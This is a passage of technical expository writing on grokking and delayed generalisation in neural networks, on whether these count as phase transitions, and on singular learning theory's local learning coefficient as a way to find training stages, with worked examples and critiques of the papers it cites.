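The sudden steps in solvable networks need no barrier, but some researchers think grokking involves one. They think a network that has memorised its training examples is stuck in one state until it jumps to another. Others attribute the delay before the network generalises to slow drift, or to how experimenters score the answers.

### The modular arithmetic experiments

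In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. If the modulus is 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input did not show that 4 comes after 3. The researchers trained it on some of the equations and tested it on the rest.

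In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on those equations was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. The rise may therefore have taken as much as nine tenths of the run. It looks abrupt partly because the plot's time axis is logarithmic, which makes the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000.

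The delay before the network generalises depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations of five objects, the network always fitted its training examples within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. But when it trained on 25 to 30% of the possible combinations, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Five such reductions would multiply the time by 5 to 8. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together.

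With weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes. Random noise in the updates also helped, but neither is essential. The million-step run used no weight decay, and some networks trained on a large enough share of the table generalised without added noise or random batches.

### Progress hidden behind flat test scores

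Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The trained network places the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. It combines the sines and cosines for a and b into those for a + b, and scores each possible answer c by

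cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

This score equals 1 when c is correct. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so its two scores add up to about 0, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When the researchers removed the activity that carried these five, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing every other frequency from its output instead reduced its loss by 70%.

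They then reanalyzed the training run using two new measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies and measures how well the circular method works by itself. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures how well the network does on its training examples without that method.

The network memorised the training data until epoch 1,400. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, its test loss stayed flat, but the restricted loss started to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was already relying less on memory and more on the circular method. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution, and the test loss dropped only then.

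The restricted loss removes what masks a network's ability, as Thelen's water tank did for infants. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to choose which frequencies to keep, and they acknowledge that their measures do not predict when the jump will come.

"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" concludes that grokking is a gradual strengthening of structure, not a sudden shift. The experiment does show that the network began learning the general method before its test accuracy jumped. But it doesn't rule out a jump between stable states, because steady change can precede one, as it did for the ball in the two-valley landscape. Some internal change was also abrupt, as the sum of the squared weights fell sharply during the last stage.

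Other results suggest that the delay and the sharpness have partly separate causes. Networks with less weight decay took much longer to generalise, and networks without any form of regularisation (anything that discourages complicated solutions) never did. With enough data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together, but the fall was still sharp.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the addition experiment with 40 random seeds in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, and some runs generalised thousands of epochs before others. Adding layers that keep a network's internal signals at a steady scale greatly reduced the delay. Hu and colleagues call these changes phase transitions, but they define the term as any lasting bend in the loss curve, so an ordinary S-shaped curve qualifies.

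### A linear model with the same delay

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports grokking in a task with almost no structure to discover. A single-layer student network learns to copy a single-layer teacher network from random inputs, and the loss landscape is convex, shaped like a single bowl.

The student's squared error along each direction of the input shrinks at its own rate:

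error at time t ∝ e^(−4ηνt),

where η is the learning rate and ν measures how much the training examples vary in that direction. The training loss multiplies each error by ν before averaging, whereas the loss on new examples counts all directions equally. If the training examples hardly vary in some direction, the student learns it slowly and the training loss barely registers the mistake, but new examples expose it fully.

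Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a fixed threshold. Accuracy is about 8% when the loss is 100 times the threshold, and 95% once the loss has fallen to a quarter of the threshold. The training and test losses both decline smoothly, but the test loss passes the threshold later, with no distinct change in the network at that moment.

If r is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and r is below 1, the delay is approximately

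ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 700 steps for 2,000 examples and about 56,000 steps for 1,111. The delay grows steeply as the amount of data approaches the minimum, as it did in Power and colleagues' experiments.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found delayed generalisation in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't use neurons. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can happen in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) shows it happening without regularisation in a solvable model. A long delay is therefore poor evidence of a phase transition.

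This explanation needs no noise, and it predicts no hysteresis or coexisting states, since a bowl has only one lowest point. It fits the arithmetic experiments less well. In the basic linear model, the loss on new examples can only fall, but in Power and colleagues' division run it rose until about step 100,000 before falling. Nanda and colleagues also saw a sudden drop in the test loss itself, which a threshold for scoring accuracy cannot produce.

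### From lazy to rich learning

A network can fit its training data while its weights barely change. Its internal features then stay close to their random initial state, and it behaves like a linear model built on those features. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a grokking network first fits the examples lazily and only later finds features that generalise. They expect a delay under three conditions:

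- The starting features suit the task badly.
- There is enough data to generalise eventually, but not so much that training and test performance improve together.
- The network starts in the lazy regime.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the slow period after the network fits its training examples. The network then drifts through the many weight settings that fit them equally well, towards settings with smaller weights. This drift doesn't have to cross a barrier, so it doesn't need noise, and this account gives no reason to expect hysteresis or two coexisting states. The delay before the network generalises should depend on the starting weights and the strength of the weight decay.

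Interventions support much of this. According to *Position* (2025), Kumar and colleagues found that the methods that move a network out of the lazy regime, such as starting with smaller weights or scaling up the target, also remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, by controlling the overall size of the weights. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, but changing the starting scale alters many things at once. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

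### A first-order transition or a glass

Boiling is a first-order phase transition, in which two distinct states, here liquid and vapour, can exist side by side. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derived such a transition for networks learning a cubic function or modular addition.

For the cubic function, Rubin and colleagues' collective variable is how closely one neuron's incoming weights match the pattern in the target. At first, every neuron's match fluctuates around zero. At the transition, a second group of neurons appears with a match near 1 or −1, which Rubin and colleagues compare to droplets forming in vapour. Over a range of conditions, both groups are present in the same network, so a researcher could look for bimodality among the neurons of one network as well as among random seeds.

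Experiments with 200 networks tested the theory, starting with 150 inputs, 700 neurons and 3,000 examples. As these numbers increased together, the step at which the networks learned the cubic part became sharper, as it must in a phase transition in the strict sense.

That step, however, occurs as the amount of noise changes, and reducing the noise has much the same effect as adding data. Training time is not a variable, because the researchers ran each network until its behaviour had settled. This also excludes hysteresis, since a fully settled network's behaviour no longer depends on where it started. The approximation in their theory also removes the gap between training and test performance, although they report similar feature learning with finite data, where the gap exists. The result is good evidence that features can arise through a real transition as data increase, but it does little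 to explain why test performance improves so late in a single run.

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) instead compare grokking to the behaviour of a glass, a disordered solid that can form when a liquid cools too fast. The glass then settles very slowly into a more stable arrangement. In their comparison, training loss corresponds to energy, memorising to the rapid cooling, and generalising to the slow settling. Ersoy and Wiesner report that this group looked for the barrier that Rubin and colleagues had proposed and did not find one.

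If grokking resembles the relaxation of a glass, the delay before generalisation should depend on how fast the network "cooled", and some extra randomness early in training should shorten it. Zhang, Shang and colleagues built an optimiser based on a method from molecular simulation. In a conference summary of *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, they report that it eliminates grokking without constraining the weights and finds generalising solutions with large weights. Generalisation therefore does not require small weights, which counts against the simplest version of the weight-size explanation.

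Real glasses also depend on their history, so hysteresis alone would not refute this account. Two clusters of networks with nothing in between would be harder for it to explain.

### Networks that start in a trap

Ersoy and Wiesner looked for hysteresis in learning by training a three-layer linear network while raising and then lowering β, the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The landscape is simple enough to work out by hand. Let λ be how strongly the network carries a feature, η the feature's strength in the data and L the number of layers. (Here η is no longer the learning rate.) If the layers share the work equally, the loss for that feature is

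F(λ) = (λ − η)²/2 + (Lβ/2)λ^(2/L).

The first term is the error and the second is the penalty. With η = 0.8 and L = 3, the penalty is 1.5βλ^(2/3). If λ grows slightly from zero, the error term falls by about 0.8λ. But when λ is one millionth, λ^(2/3) is one ten-thousandth, a hundred times as large. For any positive β, a small enough increase in λ therefore raises the penalty more than it reduces the error, and the unlearned state λ = 0 stays locally stable. With two layers the penalty is βλ, so when β is below 0.8, a small increase in λ lowers the total and the unlearned state is unstable.

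Any other resting point must satisfy

β = (0.8 − λ)λ^(1/3).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of about 0.351 at λ = 0.2, so the learned state doesn't exist when β is above this maximum. Below it there are two solutions. The smaller is the top of a barrier and the larger is the learned state. Substituting the condition for β into F shows that each solution lies λ(0.4 − λ) above the unlearned state, so the learned and unlearned states have equal loss when λ = 0.4, at β ≈ 0.295.

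| β | Learned state λ | Height of barrier above unlearned state | Loss of learned state minus loss of unlearned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.0008 | −0.197 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.006 | −0.087 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

As β rises slowly from zero, λ shrinks gradually from 0.8 to 0.2, then drops to zero at β = 0.351. If β falls again without noise, λ stays at zero throughout. This hysteresis is more extreme than in the two-valley landscape, where the ball eventually jumped back. The mathematics of dynamic systems theory carries over here, because the learned state vanishes just as the ball's valley did.

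With noise, a network stuck without a feature can still learn it. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network on two features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. They kept β at 0.361 until the network lost the weaker feature, then lowered it to 0.32 and continued training with SGD. The network recovered the feature abruptly after about 5,500 epochs. When it started from ordinary random weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs. When it started with neither feature, it needed more than 10,000 epochs and learned them one after the other.

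They also tested a law that chemists use for reactions that have to cross an energy barrier:

ln(escape time) = constant + barrier / noise level.

In SGD, the noise level is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Researchers measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds for each, and a straight line fitted the results with an R-squared of 0.991, where 1 would be perfect. This favours a barrier, but not decisively, because five settings are few and smaller steps slow down any kind of movement. If escape time were simply inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five settings would still have an R-squared of about 0.91.

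The value of β is also a problem. Ersoy and Wiesner give it as 0.32 in their text but as 0.03 in the caption of the graph of these runs. They describe the network as escaping to the state with the lowest loss, but under the formula above, the weaker feature's learned state has a higher loss than its unlearned state when β is 0.32. At 0.03 the learned state would have the lower loss, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002 high. With either value, the simple landscape doesn't quite explain the long wait before the escape.

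More importantly, Ersoy and Wiesner set up the trap deliberately, and the network with random starting weights never fell into it. The experiment therefore shows only that a trapped network can look like a grokking one, not that grokking networks are trapped. The main runs didn't even have a large gap between training and test error. Ersoy and Wiesner produced a gap by training on only 25 examples, again from a trapped start, and the network escaped after about 1,500 epochs. But its training error was also stuck on a plateau until the escape, while the networks of Power and colleagues had fitted their training examples almost perfectly long before they generalised.

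Nanda and colleagues trained their network on all the training examples at every step, so it had no noise from random batches to push it over a barrier. It still grokked, so that noise can't be the general cause of grokking.

### Phase-transition claims from 2026

Every mechanism described so far can produce a steep test curve, so a convincing claim of a phase transition needs further evidence, such as a change that gets sharper in larger systems, coexisting stable states or hysteresis. Of the 2026 papers, Ersoy and Wiesner's comes closest to providing this. They swept β and found sharp changes at 0.36 and 0.42, near the 0.351 and 0.411 that the formula gives for their two features. They also varied the noise and compared networks with different histories at the same β. Their results are good evidence of a transition in the engineered network, but a transition in ordinary grokking remains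 a proposal.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) studied networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights. Wang let large slopes spill over to other weights and measured how far the resulting cascades spread. Assuming that the size of the largest cascade is proportional to N^D, where N is the number of weights, D was about 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards. Doubling the number of weights therefore makes the largest cascade about 1.9 times as large before learning and 2.3 times as large after learning. With random slopes, D was 0.99.

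This tests more than the shape of an accuracy curve, and the random slopes are a useful control. But a change in D from before learning to after it doesn't establish that the change gets sharper in bigger networks. Wang reports that D rose continuously. The task was XOR, which has four possible inputs, and the network was trained and scored on the same four, so there was no delayed generalisation. Wang cites a companion study in which D crossed 1 in the same way in a transformer that did grok.

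*Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (Acharya and Dhakal, 2026) proposes that the generalising solution lies in a valley too narrow for the optimiser to settle in at first. Gradient descent overshoots by more and more if the step size times the valley's curvature exceeds 2. The optimiser used in the paper, AdamW, takes smaller steps once a weight's recent slopes have been large, so it could eventually enter a narrower valley. For addition modulo 41, the curvature at the solution was 721 times the initial limit.

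Acharya and Dhakal trained networks on moduli from 11 to 97 with many optimiser settings. The networks failed at moduli below 23, generalised late between 29 and 59, and generalised without the delay from 67 upwards. The results map where learning is fast or slow, and Acharya and Dhakal call the regions of this map regimes of a phase transition. But a larger modulus also produces a larger table of possible examples. If the network trains on the same share of the table, it has more training examples, and more data shortens the delay anyway.

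Acharya and Dhakal also report that adding random noise of equal strength in all directions to plain SGD does not cause grokking. This counts against the idea that any sufficiently strong noise will make a network grok. However, they planned the comparison for moduli 23 and 67, neither of which lies in the range where they found the long delay.

Other papers use the term even more loosely. In *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a stage of training a phase if its layers have a characteristic mix of two kinds of neuron behaviour. They do measure something close to an attractor, namely how much noise can be added to a training example before the network changes its answer. From this they conclude that deep and shallow networks grok by different mechanisms, which would mean no single account covers every case.

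In *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Truong (2026) proposes a class that includes both grokking and the chemistry that preceded life. Truong suggests two order parameters for this class but leaves the proofs and supporting analyses to companion papers. For now the comparison is only an analogy, though it might suggest experiments.

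## Stages of training measured by the geometry of the loss

Researchers who study grokking usually choose a task whose solution they understand, so they know what to look for inside the network. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a more general way to find changes during training. It relates learning to the shape of the loss around the network's current weights, which researchers can estimate at any checkpoint, whatever the task. Much of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, relies on this theory. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list developmental interpretability as one of six orientations in research on the inner workings of networks.

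The theory also predicts real phase transitions, though only for an idealised learner.

### Many settings for one function

A model is singular, roughly speaking, if its weights can change in many ways without changing what it computes. In the two-layer linear network, for example, only the product of the two weights matters, so weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6. The best settings form curves and surfaces instead of isolated points, and some solutions have many more nearby settings that work almost as well than others do.

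The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this room. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it by the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, this volume usually shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. If the loss for two weights is w₁² + w₂², then λ = 1, and dividing ε by 10,000 divides the area by 10,000. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, then λ = 1/4, and the same change in ε divides the area by only 10.

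When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, λ is the sum of the weights' contributions. A weight contributes 1/2 if the loss rises as its square, 1/4 if the loss rises as its fourth power, and nothing if it has no effect on the loss. Multiplying a term by a positive constant doesn't change the contribution, so w² and 5w² both contribute 1/2. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many of its weights can change with little effect on the loss.

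### Why more data favours complex solutions

The idealised learner is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates all the probabilities as examples arrive, rather than moving from one setting to the next. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL), where L is its loss.

To find the total probability of the region around a solution, we need to know how many settings contribute. Those whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n hardly count, because e^(−nL) is so much smaller for them. The remaining settings have a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The region's probability is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

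F = nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Free energy is the sum of an error term, nL, which grows in proportion to the amount of data, and a complexity term, λ log n, which grows much more slowly. A simple but less accurate solution can therefore be the most probable when data are scarce but not when they are plentiful.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.20 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.19 and λ = 50.

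| Examples n | F of simple solution | F of complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,092 | 2,361 |
| 42,600 | 8,627 | 8,627 |
| 100,000 | 20,115 | 19,576 |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, at about 42,600 examples. The switch is abrupt, since the odds go from 100 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 examples. If the differences in L and λ were both ten times smaller, the switch would happen at the same point but take about 10,000 examples. The switch therefore gets sharper as the difference in complexity grows, as a phase transition in the strict sense should.

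The Bayesian learner switches as soon as the other solution has a lower free energy, whereas the ball in the two-valley landscape jumps only when its valley vanishes. The learner's probabilities depend only on the training examples, not on which solution was more probable before, so there is no hysteresis. The control parameter is the amount of data, not training time.

### Estimating complexity at a checkpoint

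Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the weights. Starting from a checkpoint, a program changes them in small steps, each of which combines a move down the slope of the loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint),

where β is normally 1/log n. With 10,000 examples and an average rise in loss of 0.02, λ̂ is about 21.7.

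The formula works because, apart from the effect of the pull, the program visits a setting with probability proportional to e^(−nβ × rise in loss). If the loss rises with the square of a weight's distance from the checkpoint, the average rise is 1/(2nβ) regardless of steepness, because the samples stay closer to the checkpoint in steeper directions. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, that weight's contribution to λ. The procedure closely resembles Waddington's suggestion of altering a system in many ways to see which changes it resists.

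For deep linear networks, mathematicians have worked out the exact value of λ, and Lau and colleagues found that their estimates, written λ̂, matched it in networks with up to 100 million weights. For an ordinary image-recognition network the true value is unknown, so they only compared estimates across training runs. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to a lower λ̂ and better accuracy on new images.

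The estimate depends on several choices. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that researchers have to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and that enlarging it can lower λ but never raise it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects that the pull towards the checkpoint is ad hoc and that the sampling takes many passes through the data. It proposes a different measure of local volume that needs few samples.

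### Polygons that replace one another

The clearest test of the free energy formula uses a network small enough to draw. Nelson Elhage and others introduced it in 2022 as the toy model of superposition, to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In the version that Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed, the network receives six numbers, only one of which is not zero. It has to compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct all six:

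output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the six features has an arrow in a plane, given by two of the numbers in W, and a bias in b. Chen and colleagues proved that the slope of the loss is zero when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. In a pentagon, the network represents five features and ignores the sixth.

Here λ is half the number of independent parameter changes that affect the loss. The network has 18 adjustable numbers, 12 for the arrows and six for the biases. Rotating the whole pattern doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 for the hexagon and makes its λ 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 and makes λ 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.0687 and the hexagon's is 0.0482.

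With these numbers, the two-term formula gives a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included smaller terms, which matter when there are few examples, and predicted about 600. They then drew samples from the Bayesian probabilities for ten datasets of each size, and hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. This is strong evidence that the theory describes Bayesian learning in this network.

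Training with SGD produced plateaus at the same kinds of polygon. In one sequence, a network that started near a square passed through two variants of the square before reaching a pentagon. Each drop in loss came with a rise in λ̂. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though they trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the Bayesian learner to favour the hexagon. They suggest the two solutions may be too far apart or separated by a high barrier. Both kinds of learning therefore involve the same kinds of solution, but a transition in the Bayesian learner need not occur in SGD training.

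They propose the reverse, that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition. This hypothesis is weak because whenever one solution has a lower loss and a higher λ than another, the two-term formula gives some number of examples at which the preferred solution changes. The hypothesis therefore mainly predicts that λ rises when the loss drops.

### Stages in two small transformers

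Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of their small language model and of a transformer with about 50,000 weights, which learned linear regression. They smoothed each curve of λ̂ and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in what each network did and how its parts worked.

| Language model stage | Training steps | What formed |
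|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current word piece alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Use of position, and common sequences of three or four pieces |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous piece |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions nearly matched the actual frequencies of pairs. During LM2, the heads that would later continue repeated sequences began to work together before their attention patterns or the model's output showed it.

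In the regression task, each prompt contained examples of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next output. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict zero, the best answer for a network that ignores the examples. By step 40,000, it could use the examples. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final layers also fell to zero, which may be why λ̂ fell. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage.

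The stages were fairly consistent across five random seeds. All five regression runs had the same five stages. All five language models had the first four, but the last stage split further in three of them. Standard measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries in the regression run.

These results support using λ̂ to find periods worth examining, but they don't establish that a boundary is a phase transition. LM4 lasted 8,500 steps, which is too long to call a jump. A curve can also level off between two smooth changes, as it did in the linear networks. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on how often they saved checkpoints, how much they smoothed the curve and how flat it had to be. They also placed the boundaries first and then searched many measurements for changes, so it would help to know how many changes would line up with randomly placed boundaries.

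The values of λ̂ mean little here. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues multiplied the rise in loss by about 22, whereas the usual formula would give a multiplier of about 72,000 for a million examples. The smaller multiplier lets the sampler move much farther from the checkpoint, so the estimate covers a wider area than the definition of λ does. They chose this setting because the usual one requires very small steps and long sampling runs.

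The theory is harder to reconcile with the falls in λ̂ during LM3 and during the two regression stages in which weights fell to zero. A change that lowers both the loss and λ reduces the free energy for any number of examples, so the formula can't explain why the change comes late. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories of neural network development don't account for these stages.

### Training examples that help and then harm

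Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the theory to predict how the effect of a training example changes. The influence of one example on another is how much the loss on the second changes if the first counts for slightly more in training. If a Bayesian learner gives probability p to one solution and 1 − p to another, its influence includes an extra term proportional to

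p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on one example) × (difference in loss on the other).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally probable but only 0.09 when one has a probability of 0.9. Influence may therefore peak during a transition, and it can also change from helpful to harmful.

They tested this in the kind of two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues used to model children's concepts. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example worsened its predictions about sparrows. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. Removing examples for only short periods had the largest effect at the stage where they had estimated the greatest influence.

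The retraining is good evidence that the timing of an example matters, but not of a phase transition, because the steps in this kind of network are smooth. Lee and colleagues derived the changes in influence from the network's equations. A peak in influence may therefore only mark a period of fast learning. In language models, they report sudden changes in the influence of delimiters and repeated sequences that line up with known stages.

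Psychologists can add an experience to a child's life at different ages, although they can't remove one. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave infants transparent containers, but only at eight months of age. Giving the containers to infants of several ages would be a fairly direct version of the same test.

### An agent that learns to find cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Regret G, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. A learner switches from a simple strategy to a complex one when

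n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G),

where n is now the number of episodes it has seen.

The test used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and could otherwise be anywhere. The mouse and cheese had only 14,520 possible combinations of positions, so the regret could be calculated exactly. At first the network moved the mouse up or left with equal probability. Then it learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at these changes while λ̂ rose.

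Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from the mouse's movements, without using λ̂, which tests the link between complexity and behaviour better than looking for changes between boundaries in a λ̂ curve. Across 25 random seeds, λ̂ in the opening phase was 28.4 ± 5.7. In the last phase, λ̂ declined in every run while the behaviour stayed almost the same, so a change in λ̂ doesn't always mean a new ability.

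The main objection to all this work is that networks learn by SGD, not by Bayesian updating. Elliott and colleagues try to relate the two by counting every episode that has influenced training so far as part of n, but they call the precise relationship an open problem. For now, they treat the Bayesian learner as a simplified model and test its predictions on real training runs. This is a reasonable reply, but the prediction they confirmed, that loss or regret falls in steps while complexity rises, is qualitative. Saddle-to-saddle learning would produce the same pattern without a Bayesian transition. Predicting the training step at which an ability will appear would be a much harder test.

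### A test with a billion weights

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested whether changes in the geometry of the loss match changes in what the parts of a language model do. They used 154 checkpoints of the Pythia model with a billion weights and a task that required it to close nested brackets correctly. They identified 26 of its 144 components as a bracket-matching circuit by removing components and observing the effect, without using geometry.

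They then measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in each component's weights. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this sensitivity correlated with changes in the effect of removing the component (median correlation 0.51). But the correlation was almost as high (0.50) when they compared each component's sensitivity with the typical effect across all components, so most of the correlation reflects a trend that the whole model shares.

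Ji and colleagues also calculated a quantity closer to λ, which counts the directions in which a component's weights cannot move freely. It was more specific to each component, and its correlation with changes in the effect of removing a component was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. In their account, the circuit's components mostly became stronger along directions that were already constrained, which does not raise the count. The measure most like λ therefore largely failed to track the growth of the ability they were studying.

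The usual sampling method also failed at this scale. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the area around the checkpoint. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore limited their measurements to changes that preserved the predictions. Within those limits the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the next term added about 0.03% to the count at one typical setting.

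This suggests that ordinary curvature contains nearly all the local information in the large model, but it missed most of the boundaries in Hoogland and colleagues' regression run. Both results can be right, because Hoogland and colleagues used the total curvature and the steepest directions, while the count depends on curvature in all directions, including shallow ones.

The study covers one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, a separate estimate of λ ranked all 144 components much as removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. The model also learned to match brackets gradually and only partly, reaching 59.5% accuracy, so the study provides little evidence about sudden gains.

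### What an embryo and a network have in common

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) took the comparison with biological development further in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They studied the same small language model as Hoogland and colleagues, using a method based on how biologists compare cells. Biologists measure the activity of many genes in each cell and group genes that respond together. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each of the model's 16 attention heads supported or opposed a given word piece in its context. They varied a head's weights and checked whether changes that made the piece less likely also tended to raise the overall loss.

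Each word piece then had 16 numbers, which they plotted in fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method biologists use to study gene activity. The points formed a long, thin shape, which thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500 as the induction heads developed. Over the same period, the share of variation among repeated sequences along the second main axis rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

The borrowed method also revealed a pattern that earlier studies of this model had not noticed. In the plots, a group of spaces separated from the rest, and its outer edge contained spaces that followed long runs of other spaces. The model seems to count spaces. The overall arrangement was similar in four random seeds. Wang and colleagues caution that UMAP distorts distances, that the model is very small, and that the group of spaces probably depends on how their software splits text into pieces.

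The biological names add much less. Wang and colleagues describe the shape as a serpent with a back, a belly and a "spacing fin", and call its arrangement a body plan. But the points in the shape are pieces of text rather than parts of the network, and they do not divide, inherit anything or signal to their neighbours as cells do. Knowing how a fin grows therefore doesn't help predict when the model will learn to count spaces.

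Catastrophe theory could provide a deeper connection, since René Thom applied it to embryos and it shares much of its mathematics with singular learning theory. In the cusp model, an ordinary valley has a λ of 1/2. At the cusp, where a and b are both zero, the landscape is X⁴/4 and λ drops to 1/4. In catastrophe theory, then, unusual flatness marks the boundary where the number of valleys changes, whereas Hoogland and colleagues track how flatness changes during the stages between boundaries. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the changes in their plots correspond to specific changes in the geometry of the loss, but don't test this.

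The estimates are also puzzling because λ is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints during training are not at one. A sampler that starts on a slope should drift downhill, yet the estimates remain stable if the sampler is pulled strongly enough toward its starting point. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the weights may be near the minimum of some other landscape, which changes as training proceeds, though they have not worked out what that landscape would be. The network would then be like Waddington's ball in a moving valley, rather than a ball sliding down a fixed slope.

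## Experiments that change one component or one part of the data

Measuring the loss around a checkpoint can show that a network is changing, but not which part the change depends on. Thelen's group found what kept infants from stepping by adding weight to their legs and by lowering the infants into water. Researchers can run this kind of experiment more thoroughly on a network, because they can fix, remove or supply almost any part of it and then repeat the whole training run.

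### Induction heads

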